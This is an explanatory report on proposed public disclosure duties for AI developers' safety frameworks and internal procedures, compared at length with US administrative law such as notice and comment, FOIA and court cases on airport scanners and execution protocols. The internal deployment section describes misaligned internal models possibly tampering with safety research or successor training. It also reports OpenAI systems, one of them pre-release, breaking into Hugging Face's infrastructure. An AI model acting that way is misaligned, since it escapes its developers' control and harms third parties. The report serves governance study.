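# Public Disclosure Duties for AI Developers' Internal Safety Procedures

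## What would a public disclosure duty for AI safety procedures require?

Companies that build advanced AI models write their own safety rules. The rules cover how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, who may use it before release, how to protect its weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft, and when to hold a model back. A public disclosure duty would require a company to show some of these rules to people outside it. The laws on the subject mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and several identify them by the amount of computing power used in training.

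US federal agencies have worked under duties of this kind for decades. For many rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires an agency to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones before adopting the final text. This process is called notice and comment. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish some records and release others on request, subject to exemptions. The usual justification for both statutes is that agencies exercise public power. Private companies don't have that power, and they can generally keep their staff instructions confidential unless a specific law requires disclosure.

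The disclosure duties that bind government agencies do not automatically apply to private AI developers. A legislature can impose similar duties on developers by law, within the Constitution's limits on compelled speech (speech that the government requires of a person or company) and on the forced surrender of trade secrets. How much the public would learn from such a law depends on which documents it covers and what it requires developers to do with them.

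### The framework and the procedures beneath it

The document that developers most often publish is a safety framework, a general statement of how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Statutes use other names for it, such as "frontier AI framework" or "safety and security protocol". Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators increasingly treat these frameworks, which began as voluntary statements, as a way to hold companies to account.

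Operating procedures are the detailed internal instructions that put a framework into practice, such as approval steps, monitoring rules and access lists. Companies usually don't publish them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, is 21 pages long and centres on a table of four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research, especially AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, keeping a staff member in charge of the policy, running a channel for employees who suspect a breach, and commissioning a roughly annual outside review of whether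 it followed its main procedures.

Anthropic's policy is quite precise about some thresholds. The one for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly traceable to automation. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on the evaluations it would use. For the lower of the two weapons thresholds, the policy lists classifier guards (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model), access controls for trusted users and bug bounties, but adds that the specifics may change so long as the protection stays equally robust. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people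 or models. The policy does not say who receives an alert, how quickly that person must act, or who can overrule them, so it lacks the detail an employee would need to run the monitoring system or an outsider would need to check that it was being run properly.

Anthropic has occasionally disclosed more operational detail. In October 2024 it posted non-binding plans for a stricter tier of security. To get temporary access to model weights, an employee would have to answer a prompt on a hardware authentication device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for surveillance equipment. Anthropic said this was a high-level description that left out sensitive details, presumably including who the approvers are and where the fake weights are stored. Publishing the location of the fake weights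 would make them useless as decoys, so a duty to publish every operating procedure is much harder to defend than a duty to publish the framework.

In practice the two levels overlap. Developers commonly release a model with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, which may contain operating detail that the framework lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal use of a model and an appendix on how the company monitors that use. Detailed rules can also come before the framework. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released early operational guidelines for training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* while it was still working on the framework that would codify them.

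One company may have two frameworks, which also complicates drafting a law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements. The company also has an older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the statutes' computing thresholds. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A statute that orders a developer to publish "its framework" would most directly cover the compliance document. The wording would determine whether it also covered the policy that the company's staff treat as their main guide.

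### Internal deployment

Much of what outsiders would like to know concerns models that are not yet on sale. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, then employees use it for practical work, and later it goes to customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

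The practical work that a model does inside the company can include building the next model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, and evaluating other models. Earlier writers had limited internal deployment to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues reject that limit because a model sold to the public may also do privileged tasks inside the company, and a rule that covered only unreleased models would miss that use.

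A public release attracts scrutiny more or less automatically. The developer writes a system card, outside evaluators may get early access, and after the launch anyone can try the model and report what it does. An internal model has no launch. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the developer can keep retraining and redeploying it, so there may be no obvious time for a report to fall due, and outsiders who cannot use the model have little way to check what a report says. Such a model may also have access to code, weights and training data that customers never touch. If it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, it could tamper with safety research or with the training of its successor. The risk is no longer entirely hypothetical, since a pre-release model was among the OpenAI systems that broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for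 sharing AI models, in July 2026.

One company reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of developers' answers to a questionnaire, that external safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. This single self-reported answer from mid-2025 is weak evidence about practice today, but it shows that a company could treat public release, rather than internal use, as the deadline for outside testing.

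Anthropic's current policy covers part of the gap. The company commits to publishing an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. The public therefore learns of the risk after the model is in use, and only if the company judges the increase significant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a law that would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training or internal deployment, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A duty to assess these risks would not by itself require companies to publish the assessments.

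A disclosure rule might require developers to answer questions like those Charnock and colleagues list, which are mostly about operating procedures. They ask roughly how many employees can use the model and how senior they are, which uses the company forbids, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, which behaviours the company watches for, and what it will do if it sees one of them. To address the security problem, they propose giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties fuller detail.

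### Six forms of duty

People who call for "transparency" may mean any of six legal duties. The table describes the usual form of each, though a legislature could vary the details or combine several duties in one statute.

| Form of duty | Who sees the document | When | Can anyone outside change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | When the law sets a date, often after the company has adopted the document | No. Readers can criticise it, and the company can ignore them |
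| Notice before a change | Everyone, or a regulator | A set period before the new version takes effect | Not directly. Critics gain time to object |
| Public comment | Everyone | While the document is still a draft | In part. The author must answer significant comments but keeps the final decision |
| Release on request | The person who asks, who can usually pass it on | After a request, and after any dispute about exemptions | No |
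| Confidential filing | A regulator | On a schedule, or after a particular event | Only if the law lets the regulator demand changes |
| Independent audit | The auditor; the public may see the auditor's report | At intervals, or before a major decision | Usually not. The auditor recommends, unless the law makes approval a condition |

Prompt publication does not guarantee advance notice. Anthropic promises to share each new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, along with a record of what changed. A company could keep that promise by publishing on the effective date, which would give readers no warning. A notice duty would add a waiting period between publication and the effective date.

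A small episode in early 2026 shows what public comment would add. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24. Readers then noticed that one of its thresholds, the compression of two years of AI progress into one, could refer to either the pace of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, which are very different tests. Anthropic issued version 3.1 on April 2, clarifying that it meant capabilities. Outsiders evidently can improve a document of this kind, but these readers did so after the rule was in force, and Anthropic was free to disregard them. Notice and comment would have let them see a draft and required Anthropic to respond to any significant objection.

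A different weakness of release on request is that the person asking has to know or guess that a document exists. That is difficult when the document is a company's unpublished instructions for a model it has not announced.

Confidential filing lets a regulator see sensitive material without exposing it to competitors or attackers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that California's SB 53 pairs a published framework with periodic reports to a state office on the risks of internal use. Anthropic describes those reports as confidential. The drawback of confidentiality is that the public has to trust the regulator to read the filings and act on them.

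An audit can give the public an independent assessment of evidence it cannot see. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a non-public supplement to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The supplement included an internal review of the report and some results of the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers of the public version to judge its conclusions. The policy also requires a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in the company's governance, asks for one. The reviewer must assess the redactions as well as the reasoning.

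An auditor's freedom to publish matters as much as its access to information. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, place a team of six inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

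Such arrangements leave the decision about a model with the developer. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposal would go further by having government agencies or licensed third parties test models and letting regulators block a release, or even internal deployment, if they found the risk unacceptable. This power is closer to licensing than to disclosure, and a legislature could adopt any of the six duties without it.

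## When must a government agency take public comment on its internal procedures?

A government agency may have to take public comment on an instruction written only for its own staff if the instruction changes how officials treat people outside the agency. Agencies have often argued that the duty does not cover staff instructions, but courts have usually judged an instruction by its effect rather than its label. How large the effect must be depends on the wording of the statute and, to a fair degree, on the judges.

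### The steps of notice and comment

Section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the federal procedure. An agency begins by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The U.S. Code (2011) requires the notice to state when, where and how the proceedings will take place and which law authorises the rule. The notice must also give the rule's terms or substance, or describe the subjects and issues involved. An agency can therefore comply without printing a full draft, although agencies usually print one. Since 2023 the notice has also had to link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

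Anyone interested may then send the agency written data, views or arguments. The agency may hold an oral hearing, but section 553 does not generally require one. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have read this requirement to mean that the agency must answer significant comments. A rule that changes people's rights or duties normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. Anyone with an interest may later petition the agency to amend or repeal the rule.

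If the agency skips this process when the law requires it, someone harmed by the rule can sue. The court can then strike down the rule or send it back to the agency, without deciding whether the rule was good.

State procedures can be more demanding. In California, an agency must publish the complete text of a proposed regulation with its reasons, respond to comments in writing, and send the whole file to the Office of Administrative Law, which checks the regulation for legality, clarity, and necessity. Maryland agencies must estimate a proposal's economic impact, schedule a public hearing, and submit the text to a joint legislative committee. If the committee objects, the agency must withdraw the proposal, amend it, or persuade the governor to approve it.

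### The exceptions for internal matters

Section 553 exempts some subjects entirely, including military and foreign affairs, public benefits and contracts, and "agency management or personnel". The last exemption covers rules about staff leave or which office buys the printers, so an agency doesn't have to take public comment on them.

Other rules remain subject to parts of section 553 but are exempt from notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises the US Congress, explains that this exemption covers rules about an agency's own organization and procedure, rules that interpret existing law, and statements of general policy. These rules do not legally bind the public.

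A procedural rule governs how people deal with the agency, such as the form in which they file an application. It may inconvenience them but doesn't itself alter their rights or interests. An interpretative (or "interpretive") rule explains how the agency reads an existing law and adds no new duty. In a policy statement, the agency tells the public how it expects to use its discretion but leaves officials free to decide a particular case differently. These exceptions are hard to apply because an agency can write almost any instruction as advice to its own employees about how to carry out an existing law.

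The "good cause" exception, by contrast, covers rules that plainly bind the public. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and it must publish that finding and its reasons. Safety is a natural argument for using the exception. *The Good Cause Exemption from APA Rulemaking Requirements* (1983) describes a federal rule on the medical treatment of disabled newborns, which the health secretary issued without prior comment, arguing that "any delay would leave lives at risk". A federal judge struck the rule down within weeks, observing that this argument was not enough by itself because an agency could make it for practically any health or safety regulation.

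Congress can also exempt a particular programme from section 553, but according to the Congressional Research Service it must do so expressly. An agency may still have to disclose procedures that are exempt from comment, because FOIA separately governs which documents it must publish or release.

### Airport body scanners

In early 2010 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, decided to use body scanners as the first check for passengers everywhere. The machines produced a crude image of the traveller's unclothed body. By the end of the year the agency was operating 486 of them at 78 airports. Passengers could ask for a patdown instead, but many did not know they had that option.

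The details of screening were in the TSA's Standard Operating Procedures, which the public could not read. A published regulation nevertheless barred anyone from entering the departure area without complying with the procedures the agency was applying there, so the unpublished manual in effect bound travellers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had joined more than 30 organisations in May 2009 in asking for a 90-day public rulemaking. The TSA answered their substantive concerns but ignored the request for a rulemaking. EPIC petitioned again in 2010, and the agency replied that it did not have to start a rulemaking every time it improved its screening. EPIC then took the case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. Judge Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel in *Electronic Privacy Information,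 et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), considered three exceptions and found that the scanner policy fitted none of them.

The TSA first argued that the policy was procedural, because passengers had always had to pass through a checkpoint and had never been allowed to bring weapons. Ginsburg thought this description too abstract, since a scanner intruded on privacy in a way that a metal detector did not. The distinction between procedure and substance was "one of degree", he reasoned, and depended on whether the effect was serious enough to need the safeguards of public comment. Under the court's earlier cases, a substantial impact does not always make a rule substantive. Ginsburg relied here on both the kind of intrusion and its scale, remarking that few if any regulatory procedures impose so directly on so many members of the public.

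Second, the agency argued that it had merely interpreted its statutory duty to develop and deploy new detection technology. Ginsburg saw some merit in this but also a loophole. An agency with a broad statutory command could issue an equally broad regulation, such as "comply with our procedures", and then impose any specific obligation it liked by claiming to interpret that regulation. If that were allowed, agencies would seldom need to take public comment.

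The scanner policy was also not a general statement of policy. The test is whether a document binds people, either on its face or in the way the agency applies it. The TSA pointed out that it could stop using scanners whenever it wished, but passengers who arrived at a checkpoint still had to comply, and Ginsburg called the argument that they were not bound "absurd".

The court ordered the TSA to take comment on using scanners for primary screening, but did not order it to publish the Standard Operating Procedures. An agency could presumably describe a scanner programme well enough for people to object to it while withholding the instructions that would help someone evade it.

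The remedy was also mild. The court found the scanners otherwise lawful and let the TSA keep using them, because removing them would have severely disrupted an essential security operation. It told the agency to act promptly but expressed no view on whether the TSA could now invoke good cause. According to EPIC, the agency proposed a rule in March 2013 and adopted a final one in March 2016, almost five years after the decision. EPIC opposed the proposal and sued again over the final version. Passengers had continued to go through the scanners throughout, so EPIC had mainly won a chance to argue its case to the agency.

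### Lethal injection protocols

Prison departments' instructions for lethal injection are probably the closest thing in the case law to a safety-critical operating procedure. Officials write them for a small trained team, a mistake can cause great pain, and departments often resist disclosing parts of them. Prisoners have repeatedly argued that the instructions are regulations, which a state must adopt under its administrative procedure act.

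Maryland's highest court accepted the argument in *Evans v. State* in December 2006. The state's Division of Correction had written an Execution Operations Manual whose attached checklist fixed the three drugs, their doses, and the order and rate of injection. The division had not published a proposal, held a hearing or sent the text to the legislative committee. Vernon Evans, a prisoner sentenced to death, challenged only the checklist. The state argued that the checklist had no general application, concerned only internal management and did not directly affect the rights of the public. The court rejected each of these defences.

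The checklist applied generally because it governed every execution in the state. Internal management was a harder question, and Judge Wilner approached it through a dilemma legal scholars had described. If agencies had to take comment on all their internal workings, they could hardly function, but if they could avoid comment by calling a document a directive to staff, the duty would mean very little. He settled on asking whether the legislature, given the nature and impact of the directive, meant the agency to be free to adopt, change or drop it at will, without public input or legislative review.

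He thought the answer was clearly no for the checklist. Under the state's theory, officials could have changed the dose, removed a drug or substituted a different one without telling anyone outside the department. The court left alone the manual's sections on logistics, staff responsibilities and the command centre, which Evans had not challenged.

The judges also found that the three-drug method complied with the state's execution statute, so the checklist was invalid only because of how the division had adopted it. They ordered an injunction against its use until the division adopted it properly or the legislature exempted it. Death Penalty News (2009) carried a report that the department had finished draft regulations in June 2009, two and a half years after the ruling. Maryland abolished the death penalty in 2013 without carrying out another execution.

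The decision also limits who can enforce a comment duty. Three organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had sued alongside Evans, but the court held that they lacked standing because they had suffered no special harm. Without a prisoner among the plaintiffs, the checklist might have stayed in use.

The California Court of Appeal reached a similar result in a different way in *Morales v. California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation*, decided in November 2008. Two prisoners challenged a protocol for executions at San Quentin prison. The department let prisoners and the public read the protocol, but this did not change the result, because letting people read a finished document does not give them a chance to comment on a draft.

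The department argued that the protocol covered too few people to be a rule of general application. The court replied that a rule is general if it declares how a certain class of cases will be decided, even if the class is small. Here the class was prisoners with an execution date. The court also refused to apply an exception for rules that concern a single prison, because the protocol gave tasks to senior officials elsewhere and called for wardens at other prisons to help recruit the execution team.

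The judges struck down the whole protocol, but *Morales* is weaker authority on internal management than that outcome suggests. The department raised that exception only for the rules on selecting the team, and did so for the first time on appeal, so the judges rejected the argument as too late without deciding whether it was right. They also left open whether an agency may split a protocol and defend each part under a different exception.

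The judgment barred lethal injections under the protocol until the department adopted it as a regulation. According to Prison Legal News' *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA*, the department published a proposal on May 1, 2009. The Office of Administrative Law approved a version in 2010, but prisoners sued again, and a state appeals court found that this version also breached the procedure. Courthouse News reported that the department admitted it had not met the requirements. The right to readopt a rule therefore helps an agency only if it can complete the process correctly.

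In *Bowling v. Kentucky Department of Corrections* (2009), the Kentucky Supreme Court considered a different substitute for public comment, a trial. Two of the prisoners had already contested the protocol in a seven-day trial with about 20 witnesses, including several experts, and a lower court thought this was a sufficient public hearing. The Supreme Court agreed that the protocol had been examined extensively at trial but held that the trial could not replace the publication and hearing the statute required. Notice and comment is open to everyone, not only the parties to a lawsuit.

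The court split four to three, with the dissenting judges objecting to further delay in carrying out the death penalty (McVeigh and Long-Mendez, 2009). Like the Maryland court, the majority distinguished between parts of the protocol. Purely internal matters could stay out of the regulation, but the drug protocol "indisputably affects private rights", as quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Kentucky Supreme Court Puts Death Penalty on Hold*. The state could not carry out further executions until it had properly adopted the parts that affected private rights.

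Kentucky did adopt regulations, and new litigation followed. In 2011 the state's Supreme Court left in place a temporary injunction against executions, as it later recounted in *Commonwealth Ex Rel. Conway v. Shepherd*. The Kentucky Department of Corrections was still proposing new text in 2018, when a *Guide to Commenting on Kentucky's 2018 Proposed Execution Protocols* (2018) explained to the public how to respond. The department's regulation in force in 2024 is detailed. For instance, it requires the warden to check the supply of execution drugs and their expiry dates when an execution order arrives, and to order more if necessary. A state can evidently publish practical instructions for a dangerous procedure, even when it is difficult to agree on them.

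### Decisions in favour of the government

Tennessee prisoners had lost on the same issue in *Abdur'Rahman v. Bredesen*. The Tennessee Supreme Court (2005) concluded that the state's protocol, which used the same three drugs as Maryland's, did not violate Tennessee's Uniform Administrative Procedures Act. It also rejected the prisoners' constitutional claims. The department therefore did not have to readopt the protocol and could revise it without public comment.

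The federal government won too. In 2019 the Bureau of Prisons issued a new execution protocol using a single drug, pentobarbital, and prisoners challenged it in the *Federal Bureau of Prisons' Execution Protocol Cases*. They argued mainly that federal law required the government to follow more of each state's execution procedure, and the trial judge agreed and issued an injunction. In April 2020 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit lifted the injunction.

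Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, also wrote that the protocol was a procedural rule and so exempt from notice and comment, though they disagreed on the appeal's central question of what federal law meant by the "manner" of an execution. The government did not have to readopt the protocol, and it carried out 13 executions between July 2020 and January 2021.

### Why the results differ

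Part of the explanation is statutory wording. The table sets out the exemption that mattered most in each execution case.

| Jurisdiction | Exemption at issue | Did the protocol need comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Statements that concern only internal management, or do not directly affect the public's rights or the procedures available to it | Yes, for the checklist of drugs and doses |
| California | Rules that apply solely to one prison | Yes, for the whole protocol |
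| Kentucky | Internal management that does not affect private rights | Yes, except for purely internal matters |
| Tennessee | Internal management that does not affect private rights; statements concerning inmates | No |
| Federal government | Rules of agency organization, procedure or practice | No, according to two of three appeal judges |

The Maryland provisions that decided Evans's case have no equivalent to Tennessee's exemption for statements concerning inmates. Such an exemption largely settles whether an agency must take public comment on those statements. Without one, the Maryland court had to infer what the legislature would have wanted, and it relied heavily on the legislature's close interest in the death penalty.

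California law, by contrast, forbids agencies to use "underground regulations", meaning rules that fit the legal definition of a regulation but have not gone through the required procedure. The ban expressly covers guidelines, manuals and instructions, so an agency cannot avoid the procedure by calling its document something other than a regulation. The trial judge in the San Quentin case found that the protocol was an underground regulation, according to the California Court of Appeal's later decision in *Sims v. Department of Corrections & Rehabilitation*. When there is doubt about whether the procedure applies, California courts apply it.

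The tests also differ in whether the number of people affected matters. California's test depended on whether the protocol governed a class of cases, regardless of how many prisoners belonged to it. Under Ginsburg's federal test, the gravity of the effect mattered, and the large number of air passengers helped EPIC's case. A federal procedure that severely affects a few dozen people is harder to classify under that test, since its effect could count as grave or as narrow.

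The wording of the exemptions does not fully explain the rulings. Kentucky and Tennessee both exempt internal management rules only if they do not affect private rights, yet their courts reached opposite results on similar protocols. The courts disagree over whether the method of execution affects the rights of a prisoner whose death sentence is already lawful. The protocol can be seen as an instruction to officials about how to carry out a court's order, or as the document that determines how much the prisoner may suffer. The D.C. Circuit held in 1974 that rules for parole hearings were not merely procedural because they substantially affected prisoners' liberty, and Ginsburg cited that decision in the scanner case. It was therefore not certain that the federal execution protocol would be exempt.

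These cases support requiring comment on the steps that determine what happens to outsiders more than on a whole manual. The Maryland and Kentucky courts distinguished the parts of a document that needed comment from the parts that did not, and the scanner decision similarly required comment only on the policy.

### Benefit formulas and teacher scores

Agencies also put their procedures into software. Arkansas runs a programme that pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgement with a formula that used an assessment to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost a good deal of care as a result.

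Several of them sued, and in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department. The department had given public notice of changes to the programme, but the notice had not mentioned the new formula, so people who depended on the programme had no reason to comment on it. The court concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the department had failed to comply with the state's notice requirements.

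The appeal concerned a temporary order, so the Supreme Court did not finally strike down the formula. The trial judge did so in 2018, barring the department from using it until it had been properly adopted. The ruling allowed the department to propose the same formula again with adequate notice, but the department eventually moved to a different assessment system. The case is useful because an agency can easily make the same mistake, publishing a proposal and inviting comments but leaving out the part that determines the outcome. A federal agency in the same position might have had an additional defence, since section 553 excludes matters relating to benefits.

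In the Houston case, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by a score calculated from their students' test results, which was supposed to measure how much each teacher had contributed. SAS Institute, the private software company that produced the scores, treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score to check it. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' employment.

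In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union relied on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which bars the government from taking away a protected interest without a fair procedure. A job can be such an interest if the law gives the employee a legitimate expectation of keeping it. The federal trial court let the union's procedural claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their evaluation scores and so could lose their jobs over an undetected error. It rejected the union's other constitutional claims, including the claim that the scoring system was irrational.

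The claim concerned due process, not public comment. Due process gives a person a fair chance to contest government action against them. It would not entitle a parent, a journalist or a rival software company to see the formula, or give teachers a vote on whether the district should use one.

The judge also wrote that if a public agency makes important employment decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret intact. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified. It could still adopt a measure that teachers could check. SAS did not have to publish its code and could keep selling scores to other school districts.

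## When may a government agency keep its procedures secret?

A federal agency may keep a procedure secret only if a law allows it. FOIA provides nine grounds for withholding a document, and internal use alone is not enough. For three decades, agencies could often withhold a staff manual if releasing it might help someone evade the law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2011. An agency that wants to keep an operating manual secret now usually has to classify it, connect it to law enforcement, or find another statute that protects it.

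### Documents that agencies must publish

FOIA gives agencies two duties to publish information without waiting for a request. Under section 552(a)(1), as printed in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, each agency must publish in the Federal Register a description of its organisation, an account of how it generally reaches decisions, its rules of procedure, and any substantive rules, policies and interpretations that apply generally.

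Section 552(a)(2) requires the agency to put more specialised documents online. These include final opinions and orders in individual cases, policies and interpretations that the agency has adopted but not printed in the Federal Register, and "administrative staff manuals and instructions to staff that affect a member of the public". If people have asked for the same record three times, the agency must post that too.

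Staff manuals are the important category for operating procedures, and the category has two limits. The *Attorney General's Memorandum on the Public Information Section* (Clark, 1967) explained them to agencies shortly before FOIA took effect. First, the manual must affect the public, so an agency need not post one on vehicle maintenance. Second, the word "administrative" excludes confidential instructions that would stop working if outsiders could read them, such as how much a contracting officer may concede in a negotiation, how inspectors choose samples for spot checks, or how serious a violation must be before the agency acts. But Clark also recognised that the standards in a manual may decide a person's case as firmly as a document with the force of law, and he told agencies to remove the confidential parts and publish the rest.

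If an agency does not publish something that section 552(a)(1) covers, no one may be "required to resort to, or be adversely affected by" it. If the agency does not post and index a staff manual or policy under section 552(a)(2), it cannot rely on the document or cite it as precedent against a private party. In either case, the agency may still use the document against someone who had actual and timely notice of its terms.

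In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused welfare payments to a couple who lived near their reservation but not on it, relying on a limit in its internal manual. The Supreme Court held that the bureau could not use the unpublished limit to deny them benefits. Clark noted that the penalty for not publishing a rule relieves people of the rule's obligations but does not take away benefits it gives them.

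This does little to help a journalist or neighbour who wants to read a document, but section 552(a)(3) lets anyone request any other record. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. If it refuses, the requester can sue. The judge considers the matter afresh and may inspect the document in private, and the agency has the burden of justifying secrecy.

Agencies don't always post what they should. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, found that the public is too often unaware that whole categories of legal material exist. The study, *Disclosure of Agency Legal Materials* (2023), proposed that each agency write its own plan for publishing this material. ACUS then asked Congress, in *Proactive Disclosure of Agency Legal Materials*, to amend section 552(a)(2) to specify more precisely what belongs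 on an agency's website.

### The reform of 1966

The original APA of 1946 also had a section on public information, but with two large exceptions, for "any function of the United States requiring secrecy in the public interest" and for any matter relating solely to an agency's internal management. An agency could also withhold records for good cause, and otherwise had to show them only to people properly and directly concerned with the subject. In practice, officials could usually find grounds in the statute to withhold a document they preferred not to release.

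Congress passed FOIA in 1966, effective July 1967, and dropped both exceptions. A requester no longer needed a special interest in the document. Congress also replaced the general appeal to the public interest with nine exemptions, four of which matter most for operating procedures.

| Exemption | What an agency may withhold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Matters related solely to its "internal personnel rules and practices" |
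| 5 | Internal memos that it would not have to give an opponent in a lawsuit, including advice leading up to a decision |
| 7(E) | Law enforcement records that would reveal techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions, or guidelines for them if release could help people circumvent the law |
| 7(F) | Law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety |

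Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business records that a company supplied. Since 2016, to withhold a record, an agency has generally also needed to foresee that release would harm the interest the exemption protects. If only part of a document qualifies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

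President Lyndon Johnson apparently expected the reform to let agencies keep many staff instructions secret. In his signing statement, which Clark reprinted, he wrote that officials could not operate effectively if they had to publish the internal instructions that guide their decisions. Clark advised agencies that Exemption 2 reached well beyond personnel matters and protected material such as tax auditors' manuals. The courts did not finally reject that reading until almost 44 years later.

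### Secret law and internal advice

Secret law means rules or interpretations that an agency applies to people without publishing them. The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). When someone accused an employer or a union of an unfair labour practice, the General Counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decided whether to file a complaint. Lawyers in that office wrote memos explaining whether to file one and why. Sears, a retailer that had made its own accusation, asked to see memos from earlier cases, and the board invoked Exemption 5.

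The Supreme Court divided the memos by their effect. A memo explaining a refusal to file a complaint ended the matter, so it was a final opinion and the board had to disclose it. A memo directing that a complaint be filed only began a case, which the General Counsel's office would then have to argue, so the board could keep that memo confidential as a lawyer's preparation for litigation.

The Court's reasoning also explains why Exemption 5 protects advice but generally not adopted policy. Staff may be less candid in a draft if they expect it to become public, and the public has little need to know the reasons an agency considered and rejected. It has more need to know the reasons on which the agency acted, because those are in effect the agency's working law. An agency therefore loses the protection for advice that it expressly adopts as its own position.

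Later courts have treated this concern as central to the publication duties. In *Campaign for Accountability v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2020), a federal trial court in Washington said the primary objective of section 552(a)(2) is to eliminate secret law, quoting *Sears* on documents with "the force and effect of law".

### Manuals that could help people evade the law

In 1975 William Jordan, a Georgetown University law student, asked for the guidelines that federal prosecutors in Washington used to decide whom to charge. The office offered him most of a 178-page manual but withheld ten paragraphs and a six-page memo on which suspects could enter a programme instead of being prosecuted. Some of the paragraphs tied charging decisions to the amount of drugs a person had or the value of the property stolen. The Justice Department warned that if these were disclosed, drug dealers would carry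 slightly less than the stated amount.

In *William Jordan et al. v. United States Department of Justice* (1978), the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Jordan, although it agreed with the department that instructions to prosecutors were not "administrative" manuals and that the office therefore did not have to post them. Jordan had requested the instructions, and the limits on what an agency must post are not exemptions from its duty to answer requests under section 552(a)(3). To withhold them, the department needed one of the statute's nine exemptions.

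The government relied mainly on Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers an agency's internal personnel rules and practices. Judge Malcolm Wilkey replied that "personnel" rules concern things like pay, holidays and parking. The Senate and House committee reports on the bill had explained the exemption in contradictory ways. The Senate report mentioned lunch hours and sick leave, while the House report mentioned operating manuals for investigators. Wilkey trusted the Senate report, partly because a former congressional lawyer had testified that the Justice Department obtained changes to the House report after the Senate had already passed the bill.

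An exchange at a House hearing supports Wilkey's reading. Congressman John Moss, who had introduced the House bill, said he meant the exemption to cover manuals for bank examiners and guidelines for FBI agents. A Justice Department official, Norbert Schlei, told him he would then have to delete the word "personnel". Moss worried that this would "open the barn door to everything", and the word stayed in.

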